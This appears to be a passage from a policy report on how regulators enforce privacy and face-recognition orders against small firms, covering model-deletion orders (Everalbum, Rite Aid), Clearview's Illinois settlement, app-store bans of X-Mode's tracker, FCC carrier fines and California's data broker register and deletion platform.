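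British insolvency law makes it easier to name directors, because administrators must examine the conduct of everyone who was a director in the previous three years. The Insolvency Service then generally has three years from the insolvency to start disqualification proceedings. If a director agrees to a ban, the Service says, it has the same effect as a court order but requires no hearing. Breaking the ban is a crime, but ignoring an ICO enforcement notice no longer is and now leads only to a larger fine, according to Lewis Silkin's *ICO prosecutes Cambridge Analytica parent company* (2019).

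### Signs that a firm is about to close or change its name

Some warning signs appear in public registers. Kogan's company dissolved in October 2017, five months into the ICO's investigation. The UK companies registrar normally publishes a notice before removing a company, and a regulator that monitors these notices can object. A new holding company or subsidiary with the same directors is another sign, as when Kochava moved its data-broker business during the FTC's lawsuit. A change of brand is also a sign, though when X-Mode carried on as Outlogic, the FTC named both companies in its complaint.

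Other signs appear only in a firm's papers or among its customers and suppliers. Cambridge Analytica's clients asked for their money back, and it fell behind on its debts. Its owners contacted insolvency specialists on 24 April 2018, nine days before the administration began. Within a week, the group had sold its minority stake in a related company, SCL Insight, to Nigel Oakes, who was SCL Insight's majority owner and also a shareholder in Emerdata. Such a sale can be innocent, but an official should check what other assets are leaving the group.

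The ICO also found plans to move the firm's data offshore to escape regulatory scrutiny, but the firm ran out of time to carry them out.

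## Writing an order and checking that it is followed

If a firm is still in business after an investigation, the regulator can give it an order. Whether anyone can tell if the firm obeys depends largely on how the order is worded. Some orders against companies that handle photographs of faces require them to delete data and the models trained on it. Others ban a company from serving certain customers or require it to offer people an opt-out. A sales ban is easier to check than a deletion order because at least one customer knows about any banned sale, while a company can keep files it was told to delete for years without anyone outside noticing.

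### Deleting the model as well as the data

Everalbum, a San Francisco company, ran a photo-storage app called Ever. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped users' pictures by the faces in them. A help page later told users that face recognition stayed off until they turned it on. But the FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned it on for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and that those users could not turn it off. The company also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them indefinitely.

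The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* describes four occasions on which Everalbum also used images from users' photos to develop face recognition. One of the resulting systems went into the product Everalbum sold to other businesses under the name Paravision.

The FTC's order of May 2021 gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to close their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete the "face embeddings" (the equivalent of Clearview's vectors) that it had made without consent, along with any "affected work product". The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* uses that term for "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

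Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the deletion of models a "course correction", because the agency had previously let companies keep technology that got much of its value from improperly obtained data. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept the benefit of training on them. Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly in response to each example, and deleting the example afterward doesn't undo the adjustment. The most dependable way to remove the data's effect is to discard the model and train a new one without the data.

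The words "in part" make the definition broad. If one training photo in a thousand came from Ever's users, the whole model must be deleted. If a company downloads a public model and trains it further on such photos, it must delete its own version, but the public original can stay because its makers never used the photos. The definition is less clear about a new model trained to imitate the old one's answers. The new training set might contain no users' photos, yet the model would reproduce much of what the old one had learned from them. An official could settle this by expressly including models trained on a deleted model's output in the definition.

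Everalbum closed the app in September 2020, four months before the FTC announced the case. It later renamed itself Paravision and still sold face recognition after the order. In its sworn compliance report of May 2022, Paravision said it trained its products only on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees, and images from foreign suppliers whose contracts require them to get consent. It also said its technology ranked among the best in the world in standard tests. If these statements are true, the order took away the benefit of the deception without ending the business. For a company that can get lawful data, losing a model costs roughly as much as training a replacement.

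### An order against the user of face recognition

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 but did not make the technology. Two outside companies helped it build a database of tens of thousands of pictures of suspected shoplifters and other troublemakers, many of poor quality. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. The agency sued Rite Aid in December 2023 over how it had used the system. Among other failures, Rite Aid had not asked either supplier whether anyone had tested the technology for accuracy.

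Although Rite Aid was a large company, its case is a useful precedent for small AI deployers because it made a company answerable for a system it had bought. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2024) bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores and on its shopping sites for five years. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them. Within 60 days, it also had to identify every outside company that had received this material, tell each one to delete its copies, and demand written confirmation to pass on to the FTC.

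Rite Aid's order required the company to contact third parties, but a supplier that ignored its letter would not necessarily have broken the order, which was addressed to Rite Aid. The duty also left out government bodies, so police forces could keep any images they had received. Everalbum's order has no such duty, although a company that sells software can easily pass a model to its customers.

The order sets conditions for other biometric surveillance systems, and for face recognition once the ban ends. Rite Aid would have to test a system before using it and at least once a year afterwards, in conditions close to those in its stores. It would have to measure how often the system was wrong, and stop using it if there was no sound evidence that it was accurate. A company can run these tests without access to the inside of its supplier's model.

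An earlier order against Rite Aid had been hard to enforce. From 2010 the FTC required the company to ensure that its service providers protected personal data. In 2023 the agency alleged that Rite Aid had done many of its security checks orally and had no supporting documents, even for providers it considered high-risk. The lack of records was useful evidence, but the FTC did not bring the charge until thirteen years after the order. By then Rite Aid was bankrupt, and the settlement imposed no fine.

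The FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* replaced the 2010 order with the stricter one in March 2024. Rite Aid then went bankrupt again and closed all its stores, as Fox Business' *Rite Aid closes down all remaining stores after bankruptcy* reported. This happened years before the ban was due to end, so the testing rules for face recognition were never used.

### Closing a market to Clearview

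The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in May 2020 under BIPA, the state's biometric privacy law. One of them, Mujeres Latinas en Acción, works with survivors of domestic violence. Its president warned that misuse of biometric information could put survivors' lives at risk, according to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric*. The court rejected Clearview's objection to its jurisdiction in August 2021, and the parties settled in May 2022.

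The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) permanently bans Clearview from giving private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database, subject to the exceptions in BIPA, such as consent. State and local agencies in Illinois, including the police, also lost access until May 2027. In ASIS International's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI’s Overall Business*, Don Zoufal, legal adviser to the state's association of police chiefs, points out that the ACLU could not have achieved this by suing Illinois itself, because BIPA exempts government bodies.

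Clearview appears to have obeyed the ban on private customers. In July 2026 Hamilton described its customers as government agencies and their contractors only. But the order probably did not end private customers' access, though it made restoring that access unlawful. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* refers to face vectors that existed before Clearview "ceased providing or selling access" to private customers, which implies that it had already stopped when the agreement was written.

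Clearview has apparently obeyed this order while leaving fines from four EU countries unpaid. The Illinois court kept its power to enforce the settlement and can hold an American company in contempt. The rule is also clear, since a private company either has a login or does not, whereas the UK notice requires Clearview to work out which faces belong to UK residents. The ACLU and the other groups also promised not to sue again over the same practices as long as Clearview complied.

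Clearview probably obeyed mainly because the settlement did little harm to its business. It could live on government sales, which the settlement expressly allowed outside Illinois. Hamilton thought the company was unlikely to agree to any settlement that gave up its business model. Clearview would therefore probably have resisted much more if a court in its own country had ordered it to delete the whole database.

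The settlement has no system for checking compliance. Clearview does not have to submit reports or accept audits, and only the parties can enforce the terms. If someone in Chicago found a private detective using the database, they would have to persuade the ACLU or one of the other groups to go back to court.

### Opting out of a face search

The settlement also requires Clearview to let people in Illinois opt out. They upload a photograph, which Clearview uses to block search results that show them and to avoid collecting more pictures of them. Clearview has to keep some data about the faces of people who opt out so that it can recognise them later. It may use that data only for this purpose and to meet its obligations in lawsuits. The company paid $50,000 for online advertisements about the scheme, or less than half a cent for each resident of the state.

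The settlement only requires the opt-out to work "to the best of Clearview's ability", and Clearview does not have to measure or publish how often the opt-out fails. Even a low failure rate could expose someone who opted out. Suppose the opt-out misses 1% of pictures and a person appears in 50 pictures. If the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one picture gets through (1 − 0.99^50), and one link to a named profile may be enough to identify the person.

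Someone who opts out can't easily check the result, because the same settlement closes the database to private individuals. An order could solve this by providing for a paid independent auditor to check whether searches still find volunteers who have opted out. If searches for 300 different volunteers found none of them, the auditor could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. Without such a test, failures can go unnoticed for a long time. The location-data broker X-Mode, for example, ignored some Android users' opt-outs for about two years.

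### What a certificate of deletion proves

The table compares the main orders by the proof they require and the ways in which a breach might come to light.

| Order | Main duty | Proof required | How a breach might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Delete photos, embeddings and models | Sworn statements; a report after one year | A former employee, or an FTC request for records |
| Rite Aid (2024) | Stop using face recognition for five years; delete images and models | Sworn statement; replies from outside companies; yearly certificate from the chief executive | Staff, suppliers or wrongly accused shoppers |
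| Clearview's private sales (2022) | Refuse most private customers | None | A customer, a former employee or a leaked client list |
| Clearview's opt-out (2022) | Block Illinois residents who ask | None | A search by a government client |

A regulator that wants a firm to delete one country's data must first define which data it means. A face vector describes the shape of a face and does not record nationality or address. The Illinois settlement dealt with this by requiring Clearview to hide, for five years, pictures whose tags or other metadata place them in Illinois. That filter can hide a tourist's picture taken in Chicago and still show a picture of a Chicago resident on holiday in Florida. It also misses pictures without location data, which many websites remove when people upload them. The filter is easier to check than a rule about residents, but it protects people photographed in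 Illinois rather than people who live there.

Some deletion clauses achieve very little even if the firm obeys them. Clearview agreed to delete its old vectors, but the settlement let it make new ones from the same photographs while working under BIPA's exemptions, and stated that it might already have done so. Clearview could also keep the old vectors, without using them, until its duty to preserve evidence for other lawsuits ended. The class action against it reopened in July 2026, so Clearview may still have them.

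Everalbum's order handled the need to preserve evidence better. The company could keep material that the law required it to preserve, but it had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once the legal duty ended, it had 30 days to delete the material and swear that it had done so.

The public can read Paravision's compliance report because the World Privacy Forum, a campaign group, asked the FTC to publish it, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. The report has only one sentence on deletion, in which the company says it sent the FTC the required statements on time. A sworn statement has some value because an executive who lies in one risks prosecution. But it can't prove that nobody kept a backup, as Facebook found after accepting Cambridge Analytica's assurances.

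The FTC's settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group, announced in March 2026, relied on even weaker assurances. In 2014 OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The law firm Venable notes in *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) that the proposed order, unlike many earlier ones, requires no continuing compliance programme.

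The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. But according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), Clarifai certified in April that it had deleted the photos, about twelve years after receiving them, and later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It did not say how long it had used the models, and outsiders don't know whether systems derived from them still exist elsewhere.

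A regulator can ask for better evidence than a certificate. Before the deletion, the firm could list every copy, backup and outside recipient, so that an inspector can check the deletion against the list. Afterwards it could hand over the training records of any replacement model. Everalbum's order lets the FTC demand records within ten days and interview willing staff. These powers make it harder to hide a copy, though no inspection can prove that none exists.

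### What is left to delete when the model is rented

A small AI deployer that rents its model can't delete it, because the model runs on the supplier's computers. An order like Everalbum's could still cover several other things:

- Users' data, such as account details, photographs and voice recordings. Deleting these protects the people concerned, even if the product stays on sale.
- Logs of what users typed and how the product answered. These may be very private, but they are also evidence, so a regulator should copy what it needs first. The model's supplier may have its own logs.
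- Prompts, the firm's written instructions to the model, which their author could probably write again from memory.
- A search index, which finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and passes them to the model. If the firm obtained the documents unlawfully, losing the index could hurt it as much as losing a database hurts a data broker.
- Fine-tuned weights, the parameters of a model that the firm has trained further on its own examples. Under Everalbum's definition, the firm would have to destroy them if the examples included the users' data in question. The original foundation model would survive, and the firm could train it again on lawful examples.

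A firm can quickly replace an AI product's prompts and filters. FoloToy's talking bear was back on sale within weeks of losing OpenAI's model, which was harder to replace than either. A regulator that also made FoloToy delete the bear's prompts and filters would probably have delayed it by only a few days. Deleting any recordings of children would still have been worthwhile, but it would not have kept the bear off the market.

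To change what such a product does, an order has to specify what the product must not do, whichever model it uses. For example, it could require that the bear never explain to a child how to light a match. An official can check this by buying a bear and talking to it, and Everalbum's order already lets FTC staff pose as customers. Because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, the order should set the number of test conversations and how many failures count as a breach. Yearly tests like Rite Aid's would be too infrequent for this kind of product. FoloToy changed the models on offer at least twice within a few weeks, so it would need to repeat the test before each change.

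## Going through the companies the firm depends on

An order works only if the firm obeys it, but an intermediary such as an app store may be able to end a practice by refusing to deal with the firm. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such intermediaries liable for continuing to cooperate with a wrongdoer.

### When a third party makes a good enforcer

Kraakman was thinking mainly of accountants and lawyers whose clients break the law. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applies his four conditions to internet companies. The law should compel a third party to act only if:

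1. the misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty will deter it;
2. the third party does not already have enough reason of its own to step in;
3. the third party can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers; and
4. legal rules can get the third party to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

A firm that cannot pay its fines, such as National Public Data, often meets the first condition. The second determines whether an official needs a legal duty to make the third party act, since a company with its own good reasons to act may do so after a phone call. The last two are usually the hardest to meet. The third party must be able to see and stop the wrong, and the wrongdoer must not be able to switch easily to another company.

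Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent customers, who may lose a service or have to put up with checks. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) adds that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if, used alongside direct enforcement, it deters wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives would.

Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away based on simple signs, from "chaperones", who have long relationships with clients and can watch and influence what they do. An app store is mostly a bouncer, because it can scan an app for forbidden code but knows little about the business behind it.

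### The X-Mode ban

X-Mode, a location-data broker, paid app developers to include its SDK. In April 2020 its chief executive said it tracked more than 25 million devices in the United States and 40 million elsewhere, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Ban Apps With X-Mode Tracker That Sells Data*. That September its lawyers told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it was selling data from American phones to US military customers, Common Dreams' *Absolutely Sickening* (2020) reported. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, made the sales public in November and named Muslim Pro, a popular prayer app, as one source of the data.

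| Date | Event | Time since exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2020 | Motherboard reports the military sales | None |
| December 2020 | Apple and Google tell developers to remove the SDK | Less than 1 month |
| May 2021 | X-Mode transfers its business to Outlogic | 6 months |
| May 2023 | The firm begins removing sensitive places from its raw data | 30 months |
| January 2024 | The FTC announces its complaint and settlement | 38 months |
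| April 2024 | The FTC's order becomes final | 41 months |

Apple and Google told Wyden's investigators that they were banning X-Mode's SDK, according to the Benton Institute's *Apple and Google to Stop X-Mode From Collecting Location Data*. Google gave developers seven days to remove it, although its statement to Business Insider allowed up to 30 days for complicated apps. Apple gave them two weeks and said it had found the SDK in 100 apps made by 30 developers.

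The ban put pressure on the developers, who had much more to lose than X-Mode could pay them, and required nothing of X-Mode itself. In *Gay/Bi Dating App, Muslim Prayer Apps Sold Data on People's Location* (2022), the developer of a stock-trading game told The Markup that X-Mode had paid him $800 to $1,000 a month, about a quarter of his revenue. He had already stopped using the SDK by the time of the ban, but a developer in his position who kept it would have risked the other three quarters.

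Early evidence suggested that compliance was poor. *Investigation Xoth*, published by ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software, identified 199 Android apps with X-Mode's code and found in January 2021 that Google had removed only 10% of them from its store. The remaining apps were not necessarily all in violation, because developers who deleted the code in time were entitled to stay in the store, and some may still have been within the 30-day extension.

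A year later, none of the 107 apps in a sample of X-Mode's 2018 and 2019 data obtained by The Markup still appeared to contain the firm's code. X-Mode had claimed on its website to cover more than 25% of American adults each month, but its successor claimed only about 10%. Those are marketing figures, and some developers had left on their own after learning of the military sales. Still, two former employees confirmed that the firm's data collection had dropped significantly after the public backlash.

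The ban came more than three years before the FTC's order, and it probably hurt the firm more. In *Federal Trade Commission Sanctions Location Data Broker X-Mode*, the company's president, Josh Anton, told The Markup after the settlement that compliance would not require "any significant changes to business or products". But the order did restrict what X-Mode could sell, whereas the ban made it harder to collect data and had no effect on what the firm did with the data it already held.

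### What the ban missed

An SDK sends location data straight from the phone to the broker. In a server-to-server transfer, the app sends the data to its own developer, who passes a copy to the broker from a server that the app store never sees. A weather or friend-finding app has an ordinary reason to send its developer a location, so the first step doesn't look suspicious.

In *Who Is Policing the Location Data Industry?* (2022), two former X-Mode employees told The Markup that the firm got more data through server transfers than through its SDK. X-Mode's marketing, which ExpressVPN quotes, attributed most of its data to the SDK, so the proportions are uncertain. But the Wall Street Journal reported that the firm relied more on server transfers after the ban.

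Life360, an app that parents use to see where their children are, was one of X-Mode's suppliers. A former X-Mode employee described a daily process for pulling new data from Life360's servers. Life360 sold location data to about a dozen companies, but its privacy policy named only two of them. Other brokers also used server transfers. Veraset told one developer that apps could earn between $12,000 and $1 million a year by sending it their users' locations, without installing an SDK.

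Google's rules already banned developers from selling this kind of data by any method, but Google did not explain how it would detect a sale between two servers. Serge Egelman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Markup that a store can see only which SDKs an app contains and which servers it contacts. A store could require developers to name their buyers, but it could not audit the answers. For server transfers, the ban therefore failed Kraakman's fourth condition. It also failed the third, because X-Mode had another way to get the data.

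App stores can quickly remove a known piece of code, but regulators are better placed to find out who else supplies a broker, because they can demand its contracts and payment records.

The firm also changed hands, passing to Outlogic, a subsidiary of the data company Digital Envoy, on about 25 May 2021, according to the FTC complaint reproduced in Clym's *Court Case on X-Mode Social*. The new owners said they had stopped supplying American location data to military contractors, the practice that had caused the scandal, but they stayed in the location-data business, apparently on a smaller scale. A ban that covers only a named SDK can stop working when a firm rewrites or renames its code. ExpressVPN had already found a second X-Mode component under a different name, which led it to many more apps than earlier researchers had found.

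### Clearview and the platforms

Clearview, the face-search company, depended much less on the companies that tried to stop it. In February 2020 BuzzFeed News reported that Clearview was distributing its iPhone app outside the App Store, through an Apple programme meant for companies' internal apps. Apple suspended Clearview's developer account within a day or so. That stopped customers from using the iPhone app, but police could still search the database through a web browser.

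The websites from which Clearview had copied pictures had a stronger complaint. Twitter sent Clearview a cease-and-desist letter in January 2020, days after the New York Times exposed the company, and Google, Facebook, LinkedIn and the payment app Venmo made similar demands over the next few weeks. Clearview's chief executive replied that the company had a constitutional right to use public information. The letters had no visible effect on the database, which held about three billion images at the time and was several times larger by late 2022.

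A cease-and-desist letter only threatens legal action, and none of these companies appears to have sued. The law was also less favourable to them than their letters implied. In September 2019 a federal appeals court had ruled against LinkedIn in a dispute with another scraper, hiQ, finding that copying public pages probably did not break the federal law against hacking.

The platforms could not simply cut Clearview off, either, because it did not need an account or a contract to copy public pages. A website can block visitors that behave like bots, but a careful scraper can imitate ordinary readers, and hiding the pages from everyone would defeat the purpose of a public profile. Before asking a company for help, an official should therefore find out what the company supplies to the firm and whether it can stop.

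### A rule for every app at once

Apple took a different approach in April 2021, when an iPhone software update made every app ask permission before tracking its user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app cannot read the advertising ID that brokers use to link one phone's data across apps, so the rule affected firms Apple had never heard of.

Zittrain describes this kind of measure as changing the technology instead of policing its users. It avoids much of the detection problem, because the phone withholds the ID automatically and Apple doesn't have to find out which apps would have misused it.

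Apple's changes had a large effect on advertising. In February 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, estimated that they would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion. Meta was campaigning against the rule, but it gave this estimate to investors, whom it had reason not to mislead.

The effect on tracking was more mixed. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change. The apps contained about as many tracking components as before, although the change made it harder to follow individual users. Some apps still collected enough details about a phone to recognise it without the advertising ID, and the researchers found a few using a shared server to create a substitute ID, which Apple's rules forbid.

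Neither result measures the trade in location data. An app needs separate permission to read a phone's location, and people who want a weather forecast or directions have a good reason to give it. The Markup points out that once they do, Apple's policy leaves them subject to the app's own privacy practices, which can include selling the data. A location history can also identify someone without an ID. Researchers have picked individuals out of anonymised data using as few as four points. Kochava's data still covered tens of millions of phones a day when the FTC sued the company, sixteen months after the prompt arrived. That total doesn't separate iPhones from Android phones, so we can't tell from it how much of the iPhone share had disappeared.

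### Fining the phone companies

Apple and Google acted against X-Mode without any threat of a fine, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, tried to fine suppliers. Until 2019 the big mobile carriers sold their customers' locations to aggregators, which passed them on to businesses such as roadside assistance services. A carrier can locate any phone on its network from the cell towers the phone connects to, even if the customer has installed no apps.

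In May 2018 news reports revealed that people were abusing the system. Securus, which located phones for the police, asked officers to upload a warrant or similar document before each search. According to the Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), a Missouri sheriff reportedly got the data after uploading "utterly irrelevant materials". AT&T cut off the providers named in the reports and had closed its whole location programme by March 2019, according to the case summary on Oyez, a legal reference site.

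The FCC proposed fines in 2020 and imposed them in 2024, for a total of almost $200 million. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) puts them at roughly $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint, which T-Mobile had bought. The carriers had sold the data themselves and had their own legal duty to protect it, but the case is still an example of a regulator pursuing the large company at the start of a supply chain instead of the smaller ones further along it.

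The carriers could afford the fines and paid them. But they had stopped selling location data about five years earlier, so the fines cannot have caused AT&T's change, though the press reports or the FCC's investigation may have. The carriers' withdrawal did not end the trade in location data, because many buyers could turn to brokers, such as X-Mode, that collected it through apps.

### When an FCC fine becomes binding

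After paying, the carriers challenged the fines in three federal appeals courts. They argued that the FCC, by finding them liable itself, had denied them the jury trial that the Seventh Amendment guarantees in many civil cases. One court agreed with AT&T and cancelled its fine. The other two ruled against Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint.

On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that the FCC may issue these orders without a jury because they do not oblige anyone to pay. A company has to pay only if the government sues it in a federal trial court and wins. In that court the company can insist on a jury, and the court must consider the facts and the law afresh.

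Until the government wins in court, the FCC cannot seize the company's assets, charge interest or punish it for not paying. It also cannot hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings, although it may consider the underlying conduct if the company has a chance to contest the facts. The Justice Department decides whether to sue and normally has five years from the date of the order to do so.

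The ruling covers the informal procedure that the FCC uses in practice. The Court did not rule on the FCC's other option, a formal hearing before an administrative judge. It also left open whether the carriers can get their money back by arguing that the orders misled them into paying.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority about how the system should work in future, but thought the carriers deserved another chance. The FCC had told them in its orders that payment "shall be made" within 30 days. When they paid, no carrier had ever received a jury trial in a government suit to collect such a fine.

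Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) calls the decision a victory for the FCC's enforcement power, because a long investigation and a public finding of liability still pressure companies to settle. That pressure works on a national carrier, which needs the FCC's long-term goodwill. A small firm with few other dealings with the agency has less reason to pay voluntarily, and it may reasonably doubt that the Justice Department would pay for a trial.

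Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) indicates in its title that the FCC now depends more on the Justice Department for enforcement. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may refuse to pay and wait to see whether the government sues. According to one brief in the case, at least eleven other federal statutes have similar procedures, so officials at other agencies should check whether their fines bind a company immediately. By this report's definition, the 2024 orders were not binding acts, and eight years after the exposure no court had ordered a carrier to pay.

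### Who checks the gatekeepers?

X-Mode objected that Apple and Google were claiming the power to decide which companies may collect data from apps. It also complained that they had singled it out, saying that most advertising SDKs collected similar data. The second complaint had some merit, since Google did not ban Predicio, another location broker, until February 2021, according to the digital rights group EFF.

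AT&T, one of the carriers, could have insisted on a jury trial before paying anything, whereas X-Mode could lose much of its supply within a week or two without any hearing. In *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, Laidlaw (2010) observes that private gatekeepers have no general duty to serve the public interest, and that traditional accounts of gatekeeping give little attention to the rights of the people gatekeepers control. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo finds promising tools for regulators with few resources, but warns that badly designed duties could give companies "unaccountable authority".

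EFF shares the worry about app-store monopolies but still supported the bans, arguing that stores are responsible for the safety of apps they profit from. That seems right for a clear harm such as secret tracking, but the banned firm should still be able to appeal. A regulator who asks a store to act could publish the request and its reasons, so that the firm has something to challenge in court. In the United States, regulators also may not coerce companies into cutting off an organisation because of its views, as the Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Firms that depend on a single AI model supplier can also be cut off without an appeal.

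Another difficulty is that Apple and Google both sell advertising, so they may gain when they restrict a rival's access to data. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the tracking prompt. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found Apple's way of doing so neither necessary nor proportionate, partly because it burdened smaller publishers. But self-interest can also help, because a company that advertises its phones as private has a reason to protect data even when no law requires it. A practical way to judge a platform's rule is to check whether the platform applies it to its own products.

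Platforms also tend to act only after bad publicity. X-Mode's lawyers had confirmed the military sales in September 2020, but Apple and Google did not announce their ban until after Motherboard's report. Life360 agreed to stop selling precise locations to most brokers only after The Markup exposed its sales. One critic told The Markup (2022) that it "should not have taken public shaming by journalists."

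Officials can apply some of the pressure that journalists applied in these cases. Wyden's inquiry was already under way when Motherboard published its report, and Apple counted the affected apps within weeks. That suggests Apple could easily have found the SDK earlier if someone had required it to look, so a duty to scan regularly for known trackers would be reasonable. Scanning would not have uncovered the server transfers, which came to light mainly because former employees of X-Mode and Life360 talked.

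## Supervising many small firms at once

Suing small firms one at a time does not reach most of them. The FTC settled with five location-data businesses in the 28 months to May 2026, while California's register of data brokers lists more than 650 companies. At that pace the FTC would need about 300 years to cover them all. Many of those companies may be obeying the law, but a regulator that brings one long case after another can't find out which ones.

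A register requires firms to identify themselves and gives the regulator a much simpler case against those that don't. An official mostly has to check whether the firm registered by the deadline, and can avoid the argument over substantial injury that delayed the Kochava case.

### How California's Delete Act works

California adopted the Delete Act in October 2023, and the California Privacy Protection Agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, enforces it. A company that operated as a data broker in one year must register by 31 January of the next. The Act applies only to companies that count as a "business" under the state's main privacy law. A small firm with a large database easily meets that definition, which covers any company that buys, sells or shares the data of 100,000 people or households a year, or earns half its revenue from selling personal data.

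The firm has to declare what kinds of data it collected, such as precise locations, immigration status or data about children. It also has to say whether it shared data with certain recipients, including the police, the federal government and developers of generative AI. A false entry costs $200 for each day it stays on the register. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) says this applies to honest mistakes as well as deliberate lies.

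Brokers that fail to register also owe $200 a day, plus the unpaid annual fee. That fee will rise from $6,000 to $9,500 in January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *California Data Broker Updates* (2026). The fees pay for the register, so the agency's budget for this work grows with the number of firms it has to supervise. Kelley Drye's *California Privacy Protection Agency Ramps Up Data Broker Oversight* reports that 495 brokers registered in January 2025 and paid an estimated $3.3 million.

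On 1 January 2026 the agency opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one person's deletion request to every registered broker. Until then, people had to find and fill in each broker's own form. Reporters had found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code that kept the pages out of Google's search results, according to *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026).

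DROP has to let brokers identify the people who want their data deleted without giving brokers new data about them. Users first prove through a separate state system that they live in California. They then enter details such as a name, email address and phone number, and can add a phone's advertising ID or a car's identification number. DROP hashes these details, turning them into scrambled codes. The same input always produces the same code, so each broker can hash its own records and look for matches. A broker learns who made a request only if it already holds that person's details. An old email address produces a different code from a current one, so the two won't match, and people who enter more details have a better chance of deletion.

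Since 1 August 2026, data brokers have had to collect deletion requests at least every 45 days and process them, according to CPPA's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*. The law firm Paul, Weiss puts the penalty for not doing so at $200 per request per day. A broker that ignored 1,000 valid requests for 30 days could therefore owe $6 million. Most brokers can probably afford the fine for registering late, but many could not pay $6 million.

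### What the platform has achieved

More than 550,000 Californians, just over 1% of the state's population, had signed up for DROP by the start of October 2026. At least one broker had deleted data on 99% of them, and 100 or more brokers had deleted data on 70%, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). The agency calls these the results of the first three months, but brokers had begun processing requests only two months earlier. None of the deletion orders against Clearview or the location-data brokers reached so many companies so quickly.

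The figures come from the brokers themselves. After checking its records, a broker reports each request as deleted, exempt, opted out, not found or pending. A broker could report a deletion and keep a copy, as Cambridge Analytica did when it certified to Facebook that it had deleted data. Independent audits will start only in 2028 and take place every three years, according to the agency's slides, *DROP Update*. Brokers may also keep some data lawfully, including information from public records.

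People also have to know the platform exists. The agency had a one-time publicity budget of $7.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. If it spent all of that, it paid about $14 for each person who had signed up by October. A state that copied the software without the advertising might get far fewer requests.

### The cases against small brokers

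Cybba, a Boston marketing company, was the fourteenth broker the agency penalised for failing to register, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California's DROP Era Enforcement Begins* (2026). The table lists eleven of the cases. The last column shows the number of months from the missed deadline to the agency's order, or to its announcement if the order's date is unclear.

| Firm | Breach | Amount | Decided or announced | Months |
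|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growbots | Unregistered for 177 days | $35,400 | November 2024 | 9 |
| UpLead | Unregistered for 172 days | $34,400 | November 2024 | 9 |
| The Data Group | Missed the deadline | $46,600 | December 2024 | 11 |
| Infillion | Missed the deadline | $54,200 | December 2024 | 11 |
| Background Alert | Registered 250 days late | $50,000, due only if it breaks an order to stop trading as a broker for three years | February 2025 | 13 |
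| National Public Data | Registered 230 days late | $46,000 | May 2025 | 15 |
| Accurate Append | Missed the deadline | $55,400 | July 2025 | 18 |
| Datamasters | Missed the deadline | $45,000, and an end to selling Californians' data | December 2025 | 11 |
| Cybba | Unregistered for 262 days | $52,400 | August 2026 | 18 |
| LocateSmarter | Missed the deadline; made it too hard to opt out | $116,490 | August 2026 | 6 |
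| SalesIntel | Missed the deadline | $36,400, including the unpaid fee | August 2026 | 19 |

CalPrivacy's median case took 11 months, including the time before the agency noticed that a firm was missing, while the FTC's case against Kochava took about 44 months. CalPrivacy needs so little evidence that the findings of fact in its *Growbots Decision and Final Stipulated Order* (2024) take up only seven short paragraphs.

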